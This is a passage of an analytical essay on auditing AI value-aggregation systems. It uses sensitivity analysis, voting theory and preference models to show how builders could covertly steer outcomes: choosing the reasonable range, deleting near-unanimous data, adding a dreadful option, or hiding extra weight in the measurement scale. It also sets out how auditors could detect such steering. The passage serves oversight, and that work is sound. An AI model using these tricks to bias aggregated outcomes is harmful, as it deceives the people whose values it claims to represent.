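The first-order indices add up to 0.67, so interactions between levers account for the remaining third of the variance. The total indices add up to 1.6, because each interaction counts towards every lever involved. Weighting and the default have identical indices, since adding 0.10 to the sum has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.10.

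Most of this interaction comes from the choice of output measure. If the auditors measure the margin (the sum minus the threshold) instead of the winner, the first-order indices become 0.21 each for weighting and the default and 0.27 each for inclusion and distance, and interactions account for only 3% of the variance. Doubling the builders' weight looks almost as important as leaving people out when the effect is measured on the margin, but on the winner its first-order index is only a quarter as large. Both results are correct, which is a good reason to choose the measure in advance or report both.

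Real analyses can contain much stronger interactions. In one project, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They reported 1,261 results, ranging from large negative to large positive effects, and the teams' recorded choices explained only 5% of the variation. *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies* (Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues, 2025) simulated the problem with 14 choices that allowed about 2.7 million models. First-order effects explained about 30% of the variance, interactions between pairs of choices another 18%, and interactions among three or more choices the remaining 52%.

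The simulation used a sample of settings spread evenly across the possibilities instead of running all 2.7 million models. A standard method for estimating the indices takes N × (k + 2) runs for k levers, where N is often in the hundreds or thousands. With N = 1,000, four levers would take 6,000 runs, far more than the 16 that cover every combination, but 14 levers would take only 16,000.

A choice can also have little effect on its own but matter a great deal in combination with others. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 1,728 versions of a study on whether hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier. The choice of whether to put storm damage on a logarithmic scale ranked last of seven by first-order effect but third by total effect, because 99.9% of its influence depended on other choices.

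They also warn against the common shortcut of fitting a regression to the results and treating its coefficients as measures of importance. They built an example in which two choices affected the result only through their interaction, and a regression without interaction terms gave both a score of zero.

Even a total index is an average, so it can hide a rare but severe effect. Rewolinski and colleagues built a model with 12 yes-or-no choices, one of which did nothing unless six others were all switched on, in which case it cut the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. This happened in only 32 of 4,096 combinations, so the choice ranked last on average, but it ranked first when they measured the largest change each choice could cause.

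The largest change matters more in an audit of builders, because they don't pick their settings at random. If only one unusual combination in 4,096 gives them what they want, they can choose it. In the worked example, every lever gets the maximum score on this measure, because each can change the winner for at least one combination of the others' settings. Weighting has a first-order index of only 0.07, but changing it is enough to make X win once the builders have introduced the minimum age.

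### Who decides what is reasonable?

All these figures depend on the reasonable range, so whoever sets it can strongly influence the verdict. If the auditors reject the minimum age, X wins only 3 of the remaining 8 combinations. If they consider it essential, X wins 7 of 8. An auditor could also raise X's share without introducing a new idea, by keeping both minimum-age settings and adding a near-copy of another setting, such as an extrapolation that moves the large group to −0.31 instead of −0.3. X would then win 17 of 24 combinations, or 71% instead of 62.5%.

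Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Making Uncertainty Visible* how both kinds of padding distort analyses. Someone could calculate an average from a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out one observation close to the average. The results would be almost identical and would look very robust. Conversely, Katrin Auspurg criticized an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations for exaggerating the uncertainty by including many inferior models.

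The five weightings in the comment under the Arbital article show how hard it is to agree on a range for value aggregation. The commenter assigns them to imaginary people, some of whom have an obvious interest in their own proposals. Carol, who is rich, favours weight by current influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, favours future generations. The commenter thinks the five are a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives and that none is so natural that everyone would settle on it. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, since people could justifiably object whether a dictator who wanted to be fair redistributed all resources equally or left them where they are.

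Some combinations of parts of the five rules are also meaningless. Dennis wants equal weight for everyone who has ever lived. If the auditors combine his rule about whom to include with Carol's rule about weights, dead people get no weight because they have no current influence, and the result is the same as Carol's. Rewolinski and colleagues recommend treating two choices as one if the first completely determines the second, and measuring a choice's effect only where it applies. Otherwise, meaningless combinations can make a choice look less important than it is.

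A deeper objection is that the rules answer different questions. "What do living people want?" and "What would everyone who ever lived want?" could have different answers even if both calculations are robust. By tpmorris's first condition, they don't belong in the same analysis. Auspurg made a similar point about the 3.6 billion combinations. Once she fixed a clear question, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

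This objection is strong in science, where researchers are supposed to settle on a question before they answer it. But in value aggregation, the builders' power includes choosing the question. Rohrer and colleagues accept that an analysis meant to criticize a study can include different questions, as long as the original researchers might plausibly have asked them. An audit of builders has the same purpose. It should still present the questions separately, so that readers can tell whether the outcome changed because of a technical detail or because someone decided to include the dead among the people counted.

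Linde and colleagues adopt a classification that separates alternatives into those that are equally good, those that are clearly better or worse, and those that nobody knows enough to judge. They pool only the equally good ones and analyse the rest separately. Minimum ages of 17 and 18 might count as equally good, while most disagreements about inclusion and extrapolation distance probably belong in the third group. Even experts can find the sorting difficult. In one of their case studies, Linde and colleagues struggled to decide whether several machine-learning methods were equivalent, and eventually treated them as equivalent even though one had scored slightly better on a standard test.

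Independent reviewers can approve the range before the first run, as Linde and colleagues recommend. Alternatively, opposing sides can each submit the settings they consider defensible, with reasons. The auditors then report the results for each side's range and for any settings that both accept.

In the worked example, the large group's representatives might reject the minimum age while the builders' allies insist on it. X wins 3 times out of 8 in the representatives' range and 7 times out of 8 in the allies' range. The two sides have no agreed figure to report, but X and Y each win at least once in both ranges, so neither side can claim that people's values alone decide the outcome. Reporting the ranges separately also removes the benefit of padding, because extra copies on one side don't change the other side's figure.

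Opposed analyses won't necessarily lead the parties to agree. Rohrer and colleagues recount a dispute over whether digital technology harms teenagers' well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of analyses on three data sets and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues ran a different set of analyses on the same data and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. Twenge's team had changed the question as well as some technical choices. A reader who sees both ranges of results can at least find out where the teams disagree.

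A party might also nominate settings in bad faith. If it prefers the status quo, it might be able to block a change just by making every result look fragile. Requiring a reason for each nomination and letting independent reviewers reject poor ones would reduce this problem, but it would give the reviewers some of the power that the builders had. Somebody also has to speak for young children, future generations and anyone else who can't nominate settings, so choosing the parties raises the inclusion problem again. A bad choice of parties is easier to repair than a bad choice inside the system, because critics with access to the software can add a missing setting and repeat the audit before the AI acts.

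### Intent and shared bias

If an outcome depends heavily on the settings, the builders could have chosen the result, but this doesn't show that they did. Rohrer and colleagues similarly say that showing a scientist could have reached other conclusions is not an accusation of misconduct. Linde and colleagues add that auditors have the advantage of working after the original researchers, who had to proceed by trial and error and made some choices simply to get their software to run. To establish intent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as records showing that the builders had forecast the results before they chose the settings.

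Stability doesn't prove fairness either. Suppose the builders write the questionnaire that measures people's preferences, and its leading questions raise the net preference of "everyone else" from +0.1 to +0.7. The original sum rises by 0.24, from −0.16 to +0.08, and X now wins in all 16 combinations. The audit would show perfect stability, even though every result would contain the same error. An unfair choice of options would be just as hard to detect with the audit. If most people would prefer a third option that the builders left off the list, no setting of the four levers can select it.

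The auditors can also vary the questionnaire and the list of options. This works for every bias that somebody thinks of, but they also need a way to look for others.

### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, developed a wider kind of review for mathematical models that influence public policy. They call it sensitivity auditing. The title comes from a character in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, who complains when a priest tries to confuse him with Latin. Their concern is that experts can use mathematics in the same way. They propose seven rules:

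1. Check whether the model clarifies the issue or merely makes a conclusion look scientific.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those that the model's users have forgotten.
3. Look for uncertainty that somebody has understated or exaggerated for convenience.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the model transparent enough for outsiders to reproduce its results.
6. Check that the model addresses the right problem.
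7. Vary all the assumptions together and focus on the conclusion that matters.

Only the last rule describes the kind of analysis in the worked example. The others extend the review to how the builders framed the problem and what they stood to gain. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) lists motivation, power relations, hidden assumptions and normative frameworks among the things a sensitivity audit covers.

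Looking for assumptions can reveal problems that changing a model's parameters would miss. A Dutch public health institute estimated that overhead power lines might cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia in the Netherlands each year. Reviewers, working with experts from the institute, initially identified 35 assumptions behind the figure. The assumptions that probably mattered most also had the weakest support. The most troublesome were already built into numbers the institute had borrowed from other disciplines. In a value-aggregation system, the recorded preferences would be an obvious place to look for the same problem.

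A careful analysis can also mislead if it covers the wrong range. Modellers assessing the safety of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in the United States assumed that water would seep through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the repository, which pointed to a rate of about three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water could run through its cracks. Varying the seepage rate within the original range would not have exposed the mistake.

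The third rule applies to auditors and critics as well as builders. Modellers may understate uncertainty to make a result look firm, but tobacco companies exaggerated it to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. The econometrician Edward Leamer's test guards against both by counting a conclusion as sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful. The worked example fails this test because its range of conclusions includes both available options.

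Saltelli and colleagues want people affected by a model to take part in the audit alongside specialists, and these people may reject the model altogether. In one case, stakeholders examined the assumptions behind an estimate of the costs of a large nuclear accident and largely dismissed the model as a guide to policy. An audit of a value-aggregation system has to allow for participants rejecting the system, even if the outcome is stable at every setting.

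All this assumes that the auditors can find the parameters to change. If builders trained a language model to combine people's values, its weights and defaults might exist only as patterns inside the network, with no separate number to adjust. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) extends sensitivity auditing to the internals of language models and scores their properties on a graded scale instead of pass or fail.

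## Mathematical results on how far each setting can move the outcome

Mathematics can show, before anyone runs a system, how far the builders can move the outcome by changing each setting. Most of the results hold people's values fixed and change only the procedure. They therefore don't cover extrapolation distance, which changes the values themselves. Nobody can bound its effect without assuming something about how people would change on reflection. The effect of inclusion is simple to bound. If A leads B by 1,000 votes, excluding fewer than 1,000 people can't produce even a tie, but builders who can choose whom to exclude can make B win by excluding 1,001 of A's voters. The effects of weighting and defaults are less obvious.

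### Points per rank

A positional voting rule gives each option points for its place on each ballot. Multiplying all the points by ten or adding five to each never changes the winner, as *Optimal Voting* (2026) notes, so only their relative spacing matters. With three options, first place can therefore be worth 1 and last place 0, which leaves only s, the value of second place, to choose.

With the 23 ballots discussed earlier, changing s could make B or C win, but never A. The mathematician Donald Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives an example with 11 voters in which any of the three can win:

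| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

A scores 5, B scores 2 + 7s and C scores 4 + 4s. The ranking changes three times as s rises:

| Value of second place | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | A, C, B |
| Between 1/4 and 3/7 | C, A, B |
| Between 3/7 and 2/3 | C, B, A |
| Above 2/3 | B, C, A |

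Two options tie at each of the three boundaries, so these ballots can produce seven different results.

With three options, varying s can produce at most seven rankings, counting those with ties. Each result can be plotted as a point in a triangle with a corner for each option. The larger an option's share of the total score, the closer the point is to that option's corner. Three lines through the centre mark ties between pairs of options and divide the triangle into six regions, one for each strict ranking. As s goes from 0 to 1, the result moves along a straight line, which Saari (1999) calls the procedure line in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*. This line can cross each tie line at most once, so it passes through at most four regions and three ties.

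Klamler (2010), in *Geometry of Voting*, points out that if the two ends of the line (voting for one option and voting for two) lie in the same region, every rule between them gives the same ranking. An auditor then needs to check only the two ends. If the ends give different rankings, the auditor has to check the middle as well. With the 11 ballots, A wins at one end and B at the other, but C wins in between.

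The shortcut also works for longer ballots. Every schedule of points for ten options is a mixture of nine simple rules, which range from voting for one option to voting for nine. If all nine rules produce the same ranking, every schedule produces that ranking too.

If they don't, the builders may have an enormous choice. Saari (1991), in *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*, developed a geometric theory of how many rankings one set of ballots can produce. The resulting theorem, published in 1992, puts the maximum number of strict rankings for n options at

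(n − 1) × (n − 1)! = n! − (n − 1)!

With ten options, changing the scoring schedule can produce up to 3,265,920 different strict rankings from the same set of ballots, or nine-tenths of all possible strict rankings. Some set of ballots reaches this maximum. With four or more options, some sets of ballots put each option first under one schedule and last under another.

For ten candidates, the published figures are much larger: Saari's 1999 article gives over 84 million, and Klamler gives 84,830,767. These figures must include ties, because ten candidates have only 3,628,800 strict rankings. Allowing ties raises the total to about 102 million, so 84 million is at least possible.

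These are worst cases, and builders can choose the points but not the ballots. Saari and Tataru calculated that when three candidates are nearly level and the number of voters is very large, the ranking depends on s with a probability of 0.69, and all seven results are possible with a probability of 0.06. Some changes in the ranking only swap second and third place. The choice of s matters less in lopsided contests. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) studied ballots from real elections, including 521 for single seats, and found that counting methods disagree more often as a contest approaches a tie.

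Even with a small electorate, builders can sometimes make any candidate win by choosing the voting rule. Teaching slides from Colgate University give an example with 15 ballots and five candidates, each of whom wins under a different rule. A wins if voters name one favourite, B if they name two, C if three, D if four, and E under the Borda count.

Builders might reply that only one schedule is right, because opposite ballots should cancel. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A. If first place earns 1 point, second place s and last place 0, then A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2s. All three tie only if s is 1/2, which is the Borda count. Saari proved that with three options, imbalances of this kind cause all the differences between positional rules. Anyone who accepts this principle can therefore narrow the reasonable range for s to 1/2.

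However, an option that would beat every other in a two-way vote can still lose under the Borda count. In another of Saari's examples, the scores are 33 + 50s for A, 39 + 50s for B and 42 + 14s for C. A would beat either rival in a two-way vote but does not win at any value of s. Saari attributes this to the two-way votes, because they discard the information that each voter has a consistent ranking. People who favour two-way votes see the same example as a reason to reject the Borda count. An auditor who allows only s = 1/2, the Borda count, is therefore taking a side in a dispute that dates from the 1780s.

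If the system picks the winner by lottery, with chances proportional to points, the size of the points matters as well as their spacing. Under vote-for-one, B has 2 of the 11 points and an 18% chance of winning. If the builders add one point to the value of every rank, B's chance rises to 30%. The same change would have no effect on a system that always chose the option with the highest score.

### The scale for strength of preference

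Ratings carry more information than rankings, but they need a common scale. Suppose one person rates A at 10 and B at 0, while two people rate A at 0 and B at 4. If the system adds these ratings, A wins 10 to 8. If it first rescales each person's ratings so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, B wins 2 to 1.

Both methods are defensible. Raw sums reflect how much people care, but they give more influence to anyone who reports big numbers. Rescaling prevents this but gives a mild preference between two options the same weight as a strong one.

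Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, discuss the same difficulty for a person unsure which moral theory is correct, since different theories may measure value in different units. One proposal they report would give every theory's ratings the same variance (a measure of how spread out they are) instead of the same best and worst scores.

That technical change can decide an election when it is applied to people. Suppose 52 people rate A at 1 and both B and C at 0, while 48 people rate B at 1, C at 1/2 and A at 0. Everyone's ratings already run from 0 to 1, and A wins 52 to 48. But the second group's ratings are less spread out because of the middle score for C. Equalizing the variances therefore stretches that group's ratings relative to the first group's, and B wins about 118 to 110.

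Rescaling can also make the result depend on options that nobody would choose. The three people who chose B after rescaling would choose A if the list also included a dreadful option C, which the first person rates at 0 and the other two rate at −36. Those two people's ratings would then run from −36 to 4, so on the new scale each would give A 0.9 and B 1, and A would win by 2.8 to 2. Nobody's opinion of A or B would have changed, but C would widen the range of the two people's ratings and so shrink the difference between A and B on the new scale. Builders who wanted A to win could therefore add a terrible option to the list. Newberry and Ord mention this dependence on irrelevant options among the drawbacks of normalization.

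Weighted sums also rule out some outcomes whatever the weights are. Suppose A is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Bob, B is worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Bob, and a compromise C is worth 5 to each. If Ann's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, A scores 1 + 9w, B scores 10 − 9w, and C always scores 5. The scores of A and B add up to 11, so one of them is always at least 5.5 and C never wins. Newberry and Ord use a graph to make the same point, that weighted sums tend to select extremes and can miss a compromise that both sides find tolerable.

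### Averages and minimums

To make C win, the builders have to change how the system combines the values. The power mean is a family of formulas that runs from the average to the minimum. For n people with positive values u_1 to u_n, it is

M_p = ((u_1^p + … + u_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The builders choose p. At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. Lower values of p give more weight to the people who are worst off, and as p approaches minus infinity, M_p approaches the minimum. Ann and Bob get their compromise if p is below about 0.78.

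A simpler case compares an option worth 3 to one person and 0 to another with an option worth 1 to each. The first option wins if options are ranked by their sum (3 to 2) but loses if they are ranked by their minimum (0 to 1). The winner changes at p = ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. An observer may be able to estimate p from a system's decisions, but only if some of them involve a trade-off like this one.

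The outcome also depends on where the builders set zero. Adding 1 to every value turns (3,0) into (4,1) and (1,1) into (2,2). This doesn't affect a comparison of sums or minimums, but the winner now changes at p = 0 instead of p = 0.63. At p = 1/2, (1,1) beats (3,0) by 1 to 0.75, while (4,1) beats (2,2) by 2.25 to 2. A builder who has publicly committed to p = 1/2 can therefore still change the winner by redefining what counts as a life worth zero.

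### Filling in missing comparisons

A system that learns from people's choices will never see every pair of options compared, so it needs a model to fill the gaps. Language-model developers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often people will prefer one to the other. It follows that

odds of A over B = odds of A over Z × odds of Z over B.

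Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) showed in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that the predictions can become extremely sensitive to small changes in the data when some preferences are nearly unanimous. Suppose that people have compared A and B only with Z, which nearly everyone rejects, and that they prefer Z to B 2% of the time. If they prefer A to Z 98.01% of the time, the model predicts a 50% preference for A over B. If they prefer A to Z 99.99% of the time, a difference of 198 answers in 10,000, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives the higher figure.)

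The cause is clearer in odds. A 98.01% preference for A over Z is odds of about 49 to 1, while a 99.99% preference is odds of 9,999 to 1. In the model, that gap means a huge difference in how good A is, even though almost everybody prefers A to Z in both cases.

Xu and Kankanhalli proved that, for a broad class of models that depend only on differences between scores, this sensitivity has no upper limit as probabilities approach 0 or 1. By their formula for the Bradley–Terry model, a small change in the first of two probabilities more than doubles for about 7% of all possible pairs, and grows more than tenfold for about 0.3%. Those shares are small, but real judgments aren't spread evenly over all probabilities. Builders should expect near-unanimity, and so probabilities near 0 or 1, on the gravest questions, such as whether to kill everyone.

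Trained language models show some of the same behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every data set, 99% of the answers comparing the first and second animals favoured the first, and the first and third were never compared. The share favouring the second over the third varied from 0 to 100% across data sets. The trained models' preferences sometimes shifted from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some of the large shifts happened where the theory didn't predict them, and the researchers think existing biases in the model or difficulties in training may be the reason. The formulas also assume that preferences never form a cycle.

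Builders could easily exploit this when cleaning data. They could delete the few answers that favour Z, on the reasonable grounds that those people probably misread the question, and so change which of two good options the model prefers. Builders can reduce this risk by softening near-unanimous preferences, though the model then represents them less accurately. They can also ask people to rank three or more options at once, which Xu and Kankanhalli found makes the models less sensitive but costs more.

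### Defaults when people disagree

The majorities in the 23 ballots form a cycle. Saari notes that in a cycle, the option that enters last always wins if the default is to hold a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third. If B and C go first, B wins that vote and then loses to A. So the builders can elect A by choosing the order of the votes, even though A cannot win under any schedule of points.

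One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Arbital considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It suggests serving whatever they would pick if offered all three at once, serving whatever they would enjoy most, letting them choose for themselves, or working out what they would ask for after learning about their own inconsistency. These methods could lead to different pizzas, and the result of the last might depend on how the system explained the inconsistency. If it does, Arbital advises falling back on one of the other three.

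Bargaining needs a default of its own, known as the disagreement point: what each side gets if the talks fail. Suppose two people can divide 100 units, and each values a unit equally. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, chooses the division that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If the first person gets x and would get d_1 without a deal, and the second would get d_2, the product is

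(x − d_1) × (100 − x − d_2).

If both people would get nothing without a deal, the maximum is at x = 50. If the first person would get 40 without a deal, the product becomes (x − 40) × (100 − x), and the split is 70–30. In general, each person receives their disagreement payoff plus half of what remains, so raising one person's disagreement payoff by one unit increases their share by half a unit.

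The first person gains just as much if the second person's outcome without a deal gets worse. If the first would get nothing without a deal and the second would lose 40, the division is again 70–30.

Nash bargaining removes the problem of scale. Multiplying all of one person's values by ten multiplies the product of people's gains by ten for every division, so the best division stays the same. But the builders still influence the result by choosing the disagreement point.

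### The random-dictator baseline

Newberry and Ord proposed a disagreement point that is meant to protect minorities. In their imaginary parliament, delegates represent moral theories in proportion to how plausible a person finds them. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Because even a small party might win the lottery, the others have a reason to offer it something. Arbital suggested a parliament of this kind for CEV, with extrapolated people in place of moral theories.

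Thomas Cederborg objects in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this gives terrible power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose 1% of the population are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer. If a fanatic wins the lottery, each of the other people gets −100. If anyone else wins, each of them gets +1. Their expected value without a deal is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

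They would therefore rather accept a certain outcome of 0, and give up everything they hoped to gain, than gamble. This calculation gives the worst deal they would accept, and they might negotiate a better one. But the fanatics can threaten something worse than −100. At −10,000, the others' expected value is about −99, so they would agree to a lesser punishment worth −98. Cederborg argues that a very capable AI could always think of something worse, so even a tiny group of fanatics could have enough leverage.

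In this thought experiment, the default is an imaginary lottery, which exposes the majority to a cruel minority. Better extrapolation wouldn't solve this problem, because the delegates already represent their people perfectly. Dropping the lottery would, but the lottery also protects harmless minorities from the majority. Cederborg warns that without it, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

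In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The proposal dated from 2016, so the flaw may have gone unnoticed in a public document for years.

Cederborg's repair ignores any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. The rule applies to everyone, so it needs no list of fanatics. If a fanatic who won the lottery could then do nothing worse than leave the others with 0, the others' expected value would rise from −0.01 to 0.99, and the threat would disappear.

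The rule would need careful definitions. Wanting to lock up a violent man is a preference about him, and he probably wouldn't approve. A system could count that preference as concern for his potential victims, but then someone has to decide how far that reasoning extends. Fanatics might say they too are protecting people from heretics. Cederborg argues that any common-sense reading of the terms removes the threat, which seems right for eternal torture. But the builders would still have to set another parameter to handle ordinary disputes about punishment.

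Cederborg goes further by arguing against every AI that does what a group wants, including all versions of CEV, because one person among billions has no meaningful control over how the AI treats preferences about that person. The fanatics' leverage doesn't establish so broad a conclusion, since it depends on the imaginary lottery. The lack of individual control is a separate objection, and it would apply equally to a majority vote.

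### Whether self-revision erases the starting settings

Builders can defend all these choices as temporary. If the system lets people's extrapolated values rewrite its rules, a bad starting point might not matter in the end. Yudkowsky allows for this, but also allows that the process could reach several different endpoints.

Revision can erase the builders' initial choice or preserve it permanently. Suppose the builders start with double weight, and each revision removes half of the excess. After ten revisions, their extra weight has fallen from 100% to about 0.1%. The same process would also shrink the excess toward zero from a starting weight of three or four. In a second example, 60% of people want a simple majority to be enough to change the rules, while 40% want to require two-thirds. If the system starts with a simple majority, the 60% keep it, but if it starts with two-thirds, they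 are too few to change it. With the same people and the same values, whichever rule the builders chose stays in place permanently.

Cederborg's thought experiment also involves self-revision, because the delegates vote on which successor AI to build. The fanatics therefore have leverage before the system can correct the rule that gives it to them, and they can use that leverage to demand a successor that suits them.

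Builders who rely on this defence could test it by running the revision process from every setting in the reasonable range and comparing both the first outcomes and the endpoints. If the endpoints match, the starting settings affect only what the system does before it reaches them, but that could include actions that later versions can't reverse.

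## Which settings can be recovered from the outputs

An auditor who can't run the system has to work backwards from its decisions to the settings behind them. A lever's signature is a pattern in the outputs from which the auditor can infer how the builders set that lever. A lever is silent if it can change the result without leaving a signature at the auditor's level of access. A lever that is silent to someone who reads only the final decision may be obvious to someone who also has everyone's values, so any claim about detection has to state what the auditor can see.

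### Learning a planner's formula

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) asked whether an observer could work out from many of a planner's decisions how the planner trades one person's welfare against another's. For example, American health officials decided when to open schools, restaurants and gyms during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing a school helped medically vulnerable people but hurt pupils and their parents.

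They assume that the planner ranks options by a power mean, so the observer has to find p, which controls how much priority the worst off get. The observer knows what every option is worth to every person and sees which of two options the planner chose. Each choice can narrow the range of possible values for p. For example, a planner who chose (3,0) over (1,1) in the earlier example must have a p above 0.63.

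How many choices the observer needs depends on the number of people, n, and on whether the observer already knows their weights. The researchers' bounds use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of choices that could come out in every possible pattern as the planner's settings vary. Up to that number, the formula can fit anything, so the choices may reveal nothing about the settings. They proved that

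VC dimension < 2 × (log₂ n + 1) if the observer knows the weights

VC dimension < 8 × (n log₂ n + 1) if the observer doesn't.

The first bound is small because p is only one number. As p rises, the preferred option in a given pair can change at most about 2n times. A set of m pairs therefore divides the range of p into at most about 2nm intervals, and all m answers stay the same within each interval. Every possible pattern of answers could occur only if there were 2^m intervals, and 2^m soon exceeds 2nm as m grows. If the observer doesn't know the weights, they have another n − 1 numbers to find.

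The bounds can be compared for 8 groups and for the world's 8 billion people. The last two rows show how many choices would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the observer's best-fitting formula predicts new choices with an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible power mean:

| | 8 groups | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on VC dimension, known weights | 8 | 68 |
| Bound on VC dimension, unknown weights | 200 | 2.1 trillion |
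| Choices needed, known weights | 3.2 million | 30 million |
| Choices needed, unknown weights | 94 million | 2.3 billion billion |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and a real auditor would probably need far fewer choices. The difference between the columns matters more than the exact counts. Going from 8 groups to everyone on Earth multiplies the number of choices required by about nine if the weights are known, and by about 24 billion if they are not. In the second case, a system that made a million decisions a second would take some 73,000 years to supply enough choices.

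With unknown weights, the VC dimension is at least n − 1, so the data any method needs in the worst case must grow roughly with the population. (The labels on the paper's two lower bounds are swapped; only this reading is consistent with its upper bounds.) An auditor should therefore look for extra weight on a few groups, such as builders, donors or residents of one country. Extra weight on a few hundred people scattered across those groups would be much harder to detect.

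Randomness also makes settings harder to recover. If the planner's recorded choice is wrong with probability ρ, the number of choices needed to recover a setting grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². An error rate of 25% quadruples that number, and an error rate of 45% multiplies it by 100.

A formula that predicts well may not reveal p. The guarantee covers only new choices drawn from the same mix as the old ones, and if none of them requires a trade-off between the worst off and everyone else, every value of p predicts equally well. The method also requires everyone's values as an input, which in a value-aggregation system are the extrapolated values held by the builders.

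### Weights implied by a real aid programme

*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) studies PROGRESA, a programme that began paying poor Mexican households in 1997. Researchers could estimate how much different people gained from it. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, and families had to attend school or visit a doctor to receive them. The government ranked households within poor communities by a poverty score.

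A ranking of households does not by itself show which ones the planner favours, since a household can rank highly either because it would benefit a lot or because the planner gives it more weight. Suppose a poor household ranks above a rich one. If the money would help both equally, the planner must give the poor household more weight. But if it would help the poor household three times as much, the planner could give the rich household twice the weight and still rank it lower.

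To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a trial in which the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. They analysed 6,642 households that had at least one child aged 5 or under and another aged 6 to 16. They used a machine-learning method to estimate how much each kind of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then searched for the weights that, given those gains, best reproduced the official ranking.

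Indigenous households ranked 47% higher than otherwise similar households, by the researchers' measure. But they also benefited so much more from the programme that the ranking implied a weight 11.7% lower than that of other households, with a likely range of roughly 4% to 19% lower based on the standard error. If the programme had weighted all households equally, indigenous households would have ranked more than four times as high as others. An auditor who looked only at the ranking would have concluded that the programme favoured them.

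The method also detected a change of settings when Mexico introduced a new poverty score in 2003. The implied weight on indigenous households rose to about the same as everyone else's. Other estimates were much less precise. The researchers couldn't determine with any confidence the weight on a day of school or a day without illness in the original ranking, and their best estimate for a day without illness was negative.

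The researchers say only that these weights are consistent with the policy, because the officials may not have known who would benefit most, and nothing shows that they meant to give indigenous households less weight. The result also depends on which traits the researchers include. If a racially biased official produced the ranking and the analysis omitted race, the bias could look like a preference about income.

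An auditor of extrapolated values couldn't copy the most important part of this design, the randomized trial and the surveys of what people ate and how often their children were ill. Nobody can give an outcome to the idealized versions of half of humanity and measure how much better off they are.

### Weight and scale

Even perfect data on a system's decisions can't separate a person's weight, w_i, from the scale on which the system measures their values, u_i. A weighted sum uses only the product w_i × u_i, so the system makes the same choice from any list of options whether its builders double w_i or double every value in u_i.

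Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show how the scale used to measure benefits affects the weights inferred from a single decision. They consider a planner who divides a limited resource among people, each of whom gains less from every extra unit. At the best division, moving a little from one person to another can't raise the weighted total of benefits, so weight multiplied by the value of the last unit must be the same for everyone. If the last unit is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, Bob's weight must be twice Ann's. An observer who uses a scale that halves Ann's measured benefits will conclude that the weights are equal.

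They also prove that decisions made for quite different reasons, such as the predictions of a machine-learning classifier, are the best possible for some set of weights. One decision therefore can't show that a planner failed to maximize welfare, only whose welfare the planner would have had to favour, and that conclusion depends on the scale.

The problem differs for other power means. If p = 1/2, doubling someone's scale has the same effect as multiplying their weight by about 1.4 (the square root of 2). If p = 0, the scale has no effect on the ranking, because the formula is a product in which each person's weight is an exponent, and doubling one person's values multiplies every option's score by the same amount. An auditor could then recover the weights without knowing anyone's scale, but would still have to know where the builders set zero.

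An auditor needs only the product of weight and scale to measure the builders' influence. The distinction between weight and scale matters if the builders have promised equal weights, because they could keep that promise and still gain influence by measuring their own preferences on a larger scale.

### Guarantees that look like favouritism

A promise to protect people can also look like extra weight. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study AI models whose answers affect many people. They measure a person's welfare as how much better the model serves that person than a model that answers at random. Suppose the designers maximize the weighted total of welfare but guarantee each person a minimum. The researchers prove that the result is also optimal under an ordinary weighted sum with no guarantee,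 in which person i's weight rises from

w_i to w_i + η_i.

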